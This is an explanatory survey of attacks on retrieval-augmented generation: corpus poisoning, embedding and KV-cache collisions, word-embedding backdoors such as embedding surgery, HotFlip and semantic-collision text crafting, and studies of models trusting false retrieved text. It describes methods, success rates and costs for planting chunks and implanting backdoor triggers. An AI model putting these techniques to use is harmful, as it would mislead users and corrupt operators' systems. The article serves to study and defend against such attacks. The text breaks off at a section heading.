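# Poisoning document embeddings and document caches in retrieval-augmented generation, and why models trust retrieved text

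## How retrieval-augmented generation stores, finds and shares documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt so that the model can use them to answer. This lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as a firm's internal manuals or this morning's price list. The documents the system can search are called its corpus. Information the model learned in training is called its parametric knowledge.

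Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text generator with 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of at most 100 words. For each question, the system retrieved a few passages and concatenated them with the question. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, its output exactly matched the expected answer 44.5% of the time. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 34.5% without retrieval. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the index, without retraining. This also makes the index worth attacking, because anyone who can write to it can change the system's answers without modifying the model.

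Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to outside knowledge. They describe a recent shift to agentic retrieval, in which the model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

### From upload to answer

Suppose an employee uploads a PDF of refund rules to a company's support assistant. A parser extracts clean text from the file and, in the pipeline described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), keeps headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata. How the file is processed affects what the system later finds. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026) used 800 questions about Indian government regulations and found that the best pairing of parser and chunking method did not follow from how well each performed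 alone. More than 98% of the evidence survived every pairing, so nearly all the difference came from how the system ranked it.

The system next cuts the text into chunks, passages that it indexes as single units. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes a hosted service that chunks, embeds and indexes uploads automatically. By default, each chunk is 800 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and overlaps the next by 400. A 2,000-token file therefore becomes four chunks, and a sentence in the middle appears in two of them. One false sentence can then take up two places in the search results, unless a later step removes duplicates.

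An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. OpenAI's older file search tool used 256 numbers per chunk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a vector database stores the embeddings beside the original text and its metadata. With an index over the embeddings, the system does not have to compare every query with every chunk. An embedding usually depends only on the chunk's text and the embedding model, so a system can compute it once and keep it. Tang and colleagues describe an exception called late chunking, in which the model reads the whole document first, so each chunk's embedding also reflects the surrounding text.

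Some days later, a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop. The retriever embeds the question and returns the k closest chunks, called the top k. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, because embeddings handle paraphrase well but keyword search is more reliable for names and part numbers. A reranker, which is a slower and more precise scoring model, may then reorder the candidates.

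The prompt that gives retrieved chunks to the language model can be very simple. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes experiments in which the system joined the top five chunks and gave them to GPT-5 under the instruction "Based on the following context, answer the question". That template has slots for the chunks and the question, but none for who wrote or uploaded the chunks. The parser may have saved the author's name, but the model receives it only if someone designed the prompt to include it.

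*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the process as answer = LLM(Q, E), where Q is the question and E is the set of top k chunks. Accurate documents have no influence on the answer if they miss the top k, however many there are. Agentic systems repeat this process several times and use the results of each search to shape the next query, so a planted chunk may affect later searches as well as the answer.

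### Cosine similarity

Most retrievers measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query q and a chunk c,

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The dot product q · c multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. |q| and |c| are the lengths of the vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

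Take embeddings of only two numbers. The query is (1, 0). The corpus holds two honest chunks, at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and an attacker has planted a third at (0.96, 0.28). Every one of these vectors has length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product:

- planted chunk: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96
- honest chunk: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8
- honest chunk: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

The planted chunk ranks first, with a score of 0.96. If k is 1, it is the only chunk the model receives. If k is 2, the model also receives the higher-scoring legitimate chunk, and the one that scored 0.6 is dropped. Any score above 0.6 would have put the planted chunk in the top two.

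Some retrievers, including the one in Lewis and colleagues' system, use the dot product without dividing by length, so a vector's length affects its score. Doubling (0.8, 0.6) to (1.6, 1.2) leaves its cosine at 0.8 but raises its dot product to 1.6, which ranks it ahead of the planted chunk.

Real embedding models produce less tidy scores. For the query "When did we go to the moon?", OpenAI reports a cosine similarity of 0.65 for a sentence that dates the first lunar landing and shares no word with the query. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with the query but scores 0.28. Cosine similarity is meant to find text on the same subject and doesn't measure whether that text is true. An attacker also can't set a text's coordinates directly, because the embedding model computes them from the words. To reach a chosen point, the attacker has to search over wordings or make a good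 guess, such as repeating the expected question.

### Hashes, collisions and second preimages

Caches often identify text by a hash, a short value of fixed length computed from an input of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The system can store a result under the hash of its input, which then serves as the cache key. An exact-match cache hashes each new input and returns any result stored under that key. If two different texts have the same hash, the second text gets the first text's result.

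NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists the properties that should make this infeasible. Two of them matter most here. Collision resistance means that an attacker can't find any two different inputs with the same hash, even when free to write both. Second-preimage resistance means that an attacker can't take an input the victim has already written and find a different one with the same hash.

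Finding any two texts with the same hash takes far fewer attempts than matching one fixed text, because an attacker who hashes m texts of their own has m(m − 1)/2 pairs to compare. With an n-bit hash, each pair matches with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so about 2^(n/2) texts are enough. Against one fixed text, each attempt gives only one comparison, so the attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts. For the same reason, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday, while an even chance of finding someone who shares *your* birthday takes about 253. For a 64-bit key, an attacker needs roughly 4 billion attempts to find any matching pair and 18 billion billion to match a fixed text. For SHA-256, *The Birthday Problem and the Birthday Person Problem* (2026) estimates that finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, far beyond any existing computer. NIST rates its second-preimage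 strength at 256 bits, less a small correction for long messages (14 bits for a message of one mebibyte).

Those figures assume a function without flaws. Researchers have broken the collision resistance of two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin made two messages with freely chosen beginnings collide under SHA-1. Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, wrote that this cost about $75,000 and took two months. SHA-256 has resisted attack much better. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) records collision attacks on 39 of its 64 steps in theory and 36 in practice. For the harder task of finding an input that produces a given hash value, *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) reaches 20 steps.

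In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. One of those standards is a signature scheme built on hash functions, including SHA-256, so the weaknesses are probably not in SHA-256.

An attacker who can only find collisions in a cache's hash function has to get the victim to submit one of the two texts the attacker wrote, perhaps by publishing a useful document and waiting for the victim to upload it. If the attacker can find second preimages, they can also target text that the victim wrote independently.

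Much of this protection disappears if the software uses a weaker function. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues found that several widely used programs for serving language models built cache keys with fast hash functions that offer no resistance to an attacker. An attacker can work some of these functions backwards from a target value, so finding different text with the same hash as a victim's text also takes little computation. Wu and colleagues call any such match a collision, as most security writing does, even when the victim wrote one of the inputs.

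### What a system caches, and for whom

Operators save results at several points because popular documents come up repeatedly, and while embedding a chunk takes a little computation, running a large model over it takes much more. Wu and colleagues describe the common pattern, in which the software converts an input to a standard form, derives a key from it, and looks for that key among the stored ones. The caches differ in what they store under each key.

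| What the system keeps | Key | Stored value | Who might share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (embedding cache) | Usually a hash of the text, sometimes with a label for the embedding model | The text's embedding | Everyone whose text passes through the same application or embedding service |
| Internal model states (KV cache) | In a prefix cache, often a hash of a block of tokens and all the blocks before it; elsewhere, an identifier for the chunk | Attention keys and values for those tokens | Everyone whose prompts reach the same model server, or servers with common storage |
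| Finished answers (semantic cache) | The embedding of an earlier query | The answer to that query | Everyone who puts questions to the same assistant |
| Indexed copies of documents | A file or chunk identifier, or a hash of the document; searches go by embedding | Chunk text, embedding and metadata | Everyone with permission to search the same corpus |

An embedding cache saves the least per item but is easy to add, and LangChain, a popular library for building retrieval-augmented applications, includes one. A wrong entry in the cache changes which chunks the retriever finds, but not their text.

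A KV cache holds the attention keys and values that a model computes as it reads, so a wrong entry effectively changes the text the model reads. Each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so a prefix cache reuses them only when a new prompt begins with the same tokens. In RAG, the same document can appear in different positions and after different text. *SAFE-KV* (2026) notes that serving systems increasingly encode a document once and reuse its keys and values wherever it appears. This position-independent reuse saves more computation than prefix caching, but the model may answer differently than if it had processed the full prompt from scratch.

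A semantic cache compares queries by their embeddings instead of a hash, and returns an old answer whenever the new query's embedding is close enough to an earlier one. With a similarity threshold of 0.95, a stored query at (1, 0) and a new one at (0.96, 0.28) count as the same question, and the second user gets the first user's answer without the language model running. Some systems cache the list of retrieved chunks instead, which *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats as the safer choice.

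Indexed copies also behave like a cache, because they can remain after the original changes or disappears. OpenAI warns that search results may briefly include content from a removed file. An operator who deletes a poisoned document also has to consider any answers and model states that the system computed from it.

Sharing a store among more people increases both the exposure and most of these savings. A tenant is a customer or user group whose data should be kept separate from that of others on the same service. A shared cache usually separates tenants with a namespace, a label included in the key. Wu and colleagues give the form hash(tenant_id + data), so two tenants who upload the same file get different keys, and neither can read or fill the other's entry. The system then has to process the same file once for each tenant.

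Namespaces don't protect users from others in the same tenant, and a public chatbot may treat all its visitors as one tenant. They also fail if the hash is weak, since an attacker who can match arbitrary hash values can match one that includes another tenant's label. Even with a good hash, carelessly joining the label and the data can give two tenants the same hash, because tenant "1" with data "23" and tenant "12" with data "3" both produce the string "123".

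### Four kinds of corruption

The simplest kind of attack puts false text in the corpus. Every component works as designed, and the retriever delivers a document that is wrong. The attacker needs some way to get a document indexed, such as an upload form or a web page that the system collects. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add one document per target question but cannot edit or delete existing documents and has no access to the model or the retriever. PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack of this type, also relies on getting text indexed.

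An attacker can also write text so that its embedding falls at a chosen point, as with the planted chunk at (0.96, 0.28). This requires the same write access to the corpus, plus knowledge of the embedding model, a similar model to practise on, or a good guess at how users will phrase the question. Attacks on a corpus usually need both this shaping, to get the chunk into the prompt, and a false claim in the chunk that changes the answer. Against a semantic cache, the attacker can submit the shaped text as a query, which requires no write access to the corpus.

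If a cache key matches the wrong entry, the lookup returns the wrong entry even when all the documents are accurate. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study sends ordinary queries to a service and shares a cache with the victim. To target a particular entry in a hash-keyed cache, the attacker must also know how the software builds its keys and what text the victim will submit. The text is easier to predict because many prompts begin with the same fixed instructions and many documents are public.

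The remaining kind is a corrupted value under the right key. Suppose someone overwrites the honest chunk's stored embedding, (0.8, 0.6), with (0, 1). The text and key are still correct, but the chunk's score for the query falls from 0.8 to 0 and it drops out of the results. Strong hashing of the text does not help, because the hash does not cover the embedding. Direct tampering requires write access to the cache's storage. Ordinary users do not have this access, but services that pool caches may grant it to more parties than they intend. *KVShareArena* (2026) points out that when one party writes a KV cache and another reads it, the reader cannot easily check it for alterations.

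Ordinary requests alone may be enough to influence a shared document cache. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes a test in which a KV cache was computed for a passage that followed a person's family name, and only the passage's part of the cache was reused in a new prompt. The model could sometimes reproduce the name, although neither the passage nor the new prompt contained it. The paper reports this as a privacy leak, and its system now computes each document's cache from the document alone. If a system instead computes the cache with other text before the document and stores it under the document's identifier, whoever triggers the first computation has some influence over what later users receive. The leak does not establish whether that influence is strong enough to change an answer.

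## Embedding poisoning in language processing, 2017 to 2021

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used "embedding poisoning" in its original sense, an attack on a model's embedding table rather than on stored documents. The table holds one list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. A language model begins by looking up the row for each token in its input, and all its later computation depends on those rows. The table is part of the model and normally stays fixed after training, whereas a chunk's embedding is an output of the model.

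This attack is easy to confuse with two others from 2020. One adds text to a model's training data to move its word vectors. The other leaves the model unchanged and searches for unrelated text that the model will score as similar to a chosen input. They need very different kinds of access, and this determines which of them someone could carry out just by uploading documents.

### Changing the embedding table

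Most people download a large language model rather than train one from scratch, then fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own labelled examples. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) examines what happens if the downloaded model comes from an attacker. The attacker publishes weights containing a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger word, which makes it output the attacker's chosen label. The attacker can choose any weights but does not control the fine-tuning or know its settings. They have either the victim's dataset or a similar one from another domain.

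The attacker looks for weights θ that satisfy

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

where FT is the victim's fine-tuning and L_P is a loss that is low when inputs with the trigger get the attacker's label. The difficulty is that fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore minimised

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The dot product compares the gradients of the poisoning loss and the fine-tuning loss. If it is negative, a small fine-tuning step weakens the backdoor, so the second term penalises weights for which this happens.

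"Embedding surgery" is the step before this training. The attacker picks a rare trigger word, because fine-tuning will hardly touch its row in the table. They then choose N words that signal the target label (for a positive film review, words like "great"), average those words' vectors, and write the result into the trigger's row:

v = (1/N) Σ vᵢ

With N = 10, a meaningless string of letters starts out with a vector typical of praise.

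On BERT, a widely used language model of the time, the full method caused 100% of negative film reviews to be classified as positive. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The success rate was between 96.7% and 100% for toxic posts, but only 57.8% for spam, even when the attacker had the victim's dataset. Training on poisoned examples alone got 97.1% of spam through, but badly degraded the filter's performance on ordinary email, which a victim would notice.

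When fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, surgery alone flipped between 30% and 39% of reviews, while the full method flipped between 50% and 63%. Most of the attack's resilience came from combining the replaced vector with further training of the whole model.

Yang and colleagues showed that one row can be enough if the attacker optimises it directly. They froze the rest of the model and looked for a vector w that maximises

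E[ 1{ f(x ⊕ t; w) = y } ]

This is the share of sentences x that the classifier f assigns to the target label y after the trigger t is inserted. In the base version of BERT, w is a row of 768 numbers, out of about 110 million in the model. A sentence without the trigger never uses that row, so the model's output for it does not change.

Training a single vector also removed the need for the victim's data. Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger into 20,000 passages of general text and trained the vector on them. The attack succeeded on 100% of short film reviews, 98.61% of longer ones from IMDb and 99.94% of Amazon product reviews, and accuracy on clean text fell by at most 0.03 percentage points. When they retrained the entire model on the same general text instead, accuracy on the short reviews dropped from 92.55% to 62.39%. In separate tests where the victim fine-tuned the poisoned model,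 the single-vector attack still worked at least 98% of the time.

The attack worked less well when the training passages were much shorter than the real inputs. A vector trained on the brief film reviews worked on only 73.11% of Amazon reviews. The backdoor is also fairly easy to look for. Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word into a small set of clean sentences and checking whether it pushes all the predictions to the same label.

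### Moving word vectors through training text

*Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who cannot change the model directly but can add text to a public source, such as Wikipedia, on which the victim will train word vectors. The "corpus" in the subtitle's "corpus poisoning" is this training text, not a collection that a system searches.

They attacked GloVe and word2vec, two methods that give each word a single fixed vector. These methods place words close together if they often appear near each other, or if they appear in similar company. "Terrible" and "horrible" rarely occur side by side, but they have nearly the same neighbours. To move a word s towards a set of words POS and away from a set NEG, the attacker maximises

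J = ( Σ sim(s, t) over POS − Σ sim(s, t) over NEG ) / ( |POS| + |NEG| )

where sim is the cosine similarity after the victim trains on the altered text. Retraining the vectors to test every possible edit would take far too long. Schuster and colleagues instead found a formula, based on how often words occur together, that predicts the similarity well enough to steer it. Their program chooses which counts to raise and then writes sequences of up to 11 words that raise them.

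They tried this on 100 random pairs of common words, adding at most 1,250 sequences per pair to a full copy of Wikipedia. In GloVe, the attack moved the source word's median rank among its target's nearest neighbours from about 192,000 to 2. With word2vec's skip-gram method, the median went from about 182,000 to 37. An attacker who planned with only a tenth of Wikipedia did just as well against GloVe, but planning on one method and attacking the other left the median rank above 100.

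Their test on a résumé search engine comes closest to RAG. The engine expanded each query by adding the nearest neighbours of its words. The attacker put a made-up word in a résumé and edited the training text so that this word became a neighbour of a skill recruiters search for, such as "iOS". When the engine added one neighbour per word, the résumé's median rank for that skill rose from 88 to 1. For complete job titles it rose from 103 to 6.

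The same approach affected other systems that used the vectors. A program that labels names in tweets recognised 6 of about 65 company names, down from 12, and mistook 19 for places, up from 4. A translator gave a made-up English word the attacker's chosen Spanish translation in 72% of the cases where it translated the real word correctly.

A filter that used the language model GPT-2 to detect improbable text could remove 80% of the attack sequences, but it also removed 20% of the genuine tweets. When Schuster and colleagues instead built their sequences from phrases already in the corpus, the filter had to discard 70% of the corpus to catch as many.

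### Writing text that a model scores as similar

An attacker who can change neither the weights nor the training data can still choose their own words. Searching for effective words is hard because text changes in whole characters or words, so the attacker cannot adjust it by a tiny amount and see whether the score improves.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the model's gradient to estimate what each possible swap would do. They represented each position in the text as a list with a 1 for the current character and a 0 for every other. If J is the model's loss, replacing character a with character b at position i changes the loss by approximately

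∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

One forward and one backward pass through the model give these derivatives for every position and every character. Suppose the derivative is 0.1 for the current character and 0.5 and −0.2 for two alternatives. Swapping in the alternatives would change the loss by an estimated +0.4 and −0.3, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss picks the first. Because these changes are only estimates, the search keeps several candidate texts and recalculates after each swap.

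HotFlip requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's weights. Against a news classifier that read text character by character, it caused errors on more than 90% of the articles tried, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with 90% confidence. It did poorly at swapping whole words in reviews. When limited to swaps that would probably preserve the meaning, it succeeded on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

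Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, turned the goal around, and that restriction disappeared. They wanted text with a *different* meaning that the model would treat as equivalent. For an input x they looked for

c* = arg max S(x, c), with c unrelated to x

where S is the model's similarity score. They called the result a semantic collision. It is a much easier target than a hash collision, because the scores only have to be close enough and the gradient indicates which changes help. A good hash function gives an attacker no such guidance.

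Song and colleagues' method temporarily lets each position hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The mixture can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient ascent works on it. A search then picks real words near the mixture, and the two steps repeat until the score stops improving. To keep c unrelated to x, they banned the important words in x and hundreds of the words most similar to x.

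They tested fine-tuned BERT-type models on four tasks:

| Task | Measure of success | HotFlip baseline | Semantic collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases (two datasets) | Model accepts the text as a paraphrase | 54.8–67.3% | 97.3–97.8% |
| Ranking news articles | Irrelevant article reaches the top 10 | 0.0% | 49.9% |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue (two models) | Planted reply ranks first | 73.1–78.5% | 99.4–99.8% |
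| Summarising news | Planted sentence ranks first | 67.9% | 99.4% |

In RAG terms, the news result shows an attack on a reranker, not a retriever. The system used keywords to find 1,000 candidate articles, which BERT then reordered. The irrelevant articles were already on that list, between places 900 and 1,000. One of the dialogue models is more like a retriever because it embeds the conversation and each reply separately and compares them by dot product. However, its planted text was ranked against only about 20 replies, not millions of chunks.

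Most of these collisions were gibberish. A filter on improbable text could catch 90% of them while rejecting no more than 5.2% of real text. Song and colleagues also made a more fluent version by maximising

(1 − β) S(x, c) + β log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text and β sets how much fluency counts. This got only 12.3% of the articles into the top 10. It was harder to filter, though: catching 90% of the fluent collisions meant rejecting between 13.7% and 94.9% of real text, depending on the task.

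Collisions also depended heavily on the model. In the paraphrase test, 64.5% of the unconstrained collisions still worked on a copy of BERT fine-tuned from a different random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa, a related model with separate pretraining.

### What an uploader can use

A typical RAG system embeds an uploaded document without changing the embedding model's weights. The upload adds new points to the index without moving the old ones. An uploader therefore cannot perform embedding surgery or replace a word vector. The method in *Humpty Dumpty* does not apply either, because it works by influencing a training run and an upload does not start one.

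That could change if the operator later fine-tuned the embedding model on uploaded documents, which would make them training data. An attack like that of Schuster and colleagues might then become possible. This is only an inference, because they tested methods that give each word one fixed vector. Current embedding models compute a vector from the whole passage, and a formula based on word counts may not predict how fine-tuning would change them.

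Poisoned weights still endanger RAG, but the attacker is whoever supplies the model. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) describes later work that implants backdoors by editing a foundation model's weights directly. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the older name in *Embedding Poisoning* for an attack in which a malicious model file tampers with the output of a chat model's embedding layer.

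Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) applied the idea to retrievers in *Backdoor in the Loop*. In their attack, the victim downloads a poisoned retriever and runs it over a clean corpus. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, changed by less than 2 points out of 100 on questions without a trigger. On questions with a trigger, it fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points because the retriever returned irrelevant passages. Two of the three triggers were ordinary English words that a user might type by chance. The paper also describes an earlier backdoor, BaD-DPR. When a query contains certain grammatical errors, BaD-DPR favours passages that the attacker has inserted into the corpus, so the attack needs write access to the corpus as well as a poisoned model.

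A semantic collision attack requires inserting only text, and Song and colleagues gave inserting documents into a retrieval system as an example. Finding that text requires white-box access to the embedding model, but many embedding models are free to download. An attacker who knows which one the system uses can run the search on their own computer and upload the result.

### Repeating the attack on newer embedding models

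Researchers have since reproduced the central finding on current retrievers. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) used HotFlip to write documents for a model from the BGE family. The documents had an average cosine similarity of 0.771 to the target query, and a single document scored high enough to enter the top k for 92% of the targets. The HotFlip text was not fluent, but fluent documents that repeated the query's wording and added a false claim worked equally well. An attacker who can guess the question may therefore not need gradients.

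HotFlip has been much less effective against newer retrievers when the attacker doesn't know the exact question. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) added 50 adversarial passages to a corpus of millions. At least one of them ranked in the top 20 for 94.8% of unseen questions with Contriever, an older retriever, but for 21.2% with BGE-M3, 5.2% with Qwen3 and none with GTE. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) had found a similar decline with more recent retrievers, and poor results when the attacker had no access to the target model.

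This decline does not show that newer models are safe, since some of it may come from HotFlip's limits as a search method. *TROPT* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of text search, reached success rates of 72% to 76% with 10 passages in a corpus of 8 million, aimed at questions about a single topic. One of its two targets was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are not public. The attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) also needed only the ability to submit text and receive embeddings. One malicious text per query reliably reached the top five results, and using a larger or newer model gave no protection. Producing the optimised fragment cost between $0.21 and $0.76 on the commercial services priced in the paper.

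The mismatch also appears in queries. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found that strings of meaningless symbols often retrieved the same top result as a real query with BGE, Qwen3 and Jina models.

The attacker's choice of model to practise on still matters. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), which describes an attack on semantic caches, found that crafted text transferred better between embedding models with similar architectures and training. That fits the earlier failure to transfer from BERT to RoBERTa. Operators therefore gain some protection by keeping their choice of embedding model secret, at least against attackers who cannot send it text and read back the embeddings.

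## Why models treat retrieved text as fact, 2020 to 2026

A planted chunk in the top k does harm only if the model uses it. When a chunk gives a false answer and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it, models frequently repeat that answer, even on questions they get right without documents. Researchers call this disagreement between the chunk and what the model already knows one kind of knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the standard classification, which separates conflicts between the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge from conflicts among the retrieved documents. Early studies disagreed about whether models usually follow the prompt or their parametric knowledge, largely because researchers wrote the false documents in different ways.

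### From stubborn models to credulous ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name, place, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the supporting passage. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and then calculated a memorisation ratio:

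M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that match neither.

When the text gave a substitute answer, a T5 model trained on Natural Questions kept its original answer 27.1% of the time on test questions whose answers also appeared in its training data. The rate was only 1.5% on other questions, so the model mostly resisted substitutions when it had seen the answer in training. On familiar questions, the rate rose from below 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Models also resisted absurd substitutions more. When a name replaced a date or number as the answer to a familiar question, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time. Longpre and colleagues suggested that such models might be partly robust to index poisoning,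 but only where the planted answer was obviously false.

Swapping one name in a passage leaves other details that support the old answer. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) thought this might explain why models seemed to stubbornly keep their original answers. They asked each model a question without documents, recorded its answer and supporting explanation, and had ChatGPT write a new passage arguing for a different answer. They discarded passages that did not support the new answer and questions where the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation.

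When the prompt contained only passages supporting the new answer, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%. With one passage for each answer, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. With two passages for the new answer and one for the original, they were 30.0% and 50.3%. A false document therefore worked best when no other document contradicted it. However, keeping the original answer was not always right, because GPT-4 had initially answered only 50.8% of these questions correctly.

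In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how large an error a model would accept from a retrieved document. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to anything from a near match to a joke. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and its own 32.7%. The best of the six models, the then-current Claude Opus, followed the false document 31.3% of the time.

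The models adopted small errors more often than large ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 20 mg, when the reference value was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when an altered document gave that figure, but 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The models that expose token probabilities were also less likely to follow the document when they had assigned their own answer a high probability. An attacker is therefore most likely to succeed with a plausible error on a question where the model assigns its own answer a low probability.

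### Results on newer models

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) ran a similar test on a complete retrieval pipeline. They rewrote questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, as short reference articles that state the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four types of corruption at three levels of severity. The full collection held 182,546 documents. For each of 700 questions, the retriever returned five chunks, and the model received a neutral prompt with no warning about errors.

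| Model | No retrieval | Accurate articles | Article gives a false answer | Article gives both answers | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 74.7% |

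Every model was less accurate with articles containing false answers than with no retrieval, although the difference was small for Opus 4.6. Knowing more did not protect a model from false articles, since Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6 without documents but 45 points lower when the articles were false. Documents with numerical typos or irrelevant filler, which kept the right answer, lowered no model's accuracy by more than 10 points compared with accurate articles.

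The design makes both the benefit and the damage larger than they would be in most deployments. Each article names the exam option and describes its information as coming from authoritative references. In the false-answer test, the retriever could search only one kind of corrupted article, so it could not return an accurate article on the same question. The models did much better with the mixed collection, which also had accurate articles, even though about 79% of the retrieved chunks were corrupted. However, half of the corrupted versions contained only typos or filler, which makes this result less reassuring.

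A false document can mislead a model even if it is only one sentence long. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, these models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct answer for the false sentence to override. However, the rates were just as high for the third of questions about the best-known subjects. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that newer models may check bare assertions against their own knowledge more aggressively, but Jeripity Venkata's results show little sign of this.

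The models resisted more if they had answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%, and both fell to about 71% for the best-known subjects. A typical RAG prompt supplies the documents before the model has answered, so the model doesn't get this benefit.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) tested newer models with misleading worked examples in the prompt instead of retrieved documents. Among answers that matched either the examples or reality, GPT-5.6 Sol's matched reality 55.08% of the time. Every other leading model tested scored below 50%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.56%. Among Qwen3 models that had received only their initial training, the larger ones resisted the misleading examples less, the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues found in 2021. Both trends may be real, since a larger model memorises more of its training answers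 and also picks up patterns in its prompt more easily.

### What the prompt asks for

Models defer to retrieved text partly because they are following instructions. The standard prompt in *ClashEval*, which Wu, Wu and Zou based on templates from LangChain and LlamaIndex, another RAG library, reads "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." A model that answers from a false document is doing what this prompt asks. Wu, Wu and Zou also tested GPT-4 with a strict prompt that forbade it to use prior knowledge and a loose one that asked it to use reasonable judgment. GPT-4 followed documents less often with the loose prompt, particularly when it was confident in its own answer.

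Instructions can greatly change how often a model defers to retrieved text. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same 100 false sentences under two instructions. When told to answer only from the document, all five followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. For at least the three commercial models, deference is a default that an instruction can mostly switch off. The experiment did not test text that an attacker had written to get around the instruction.

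### What training and benchmarks reward

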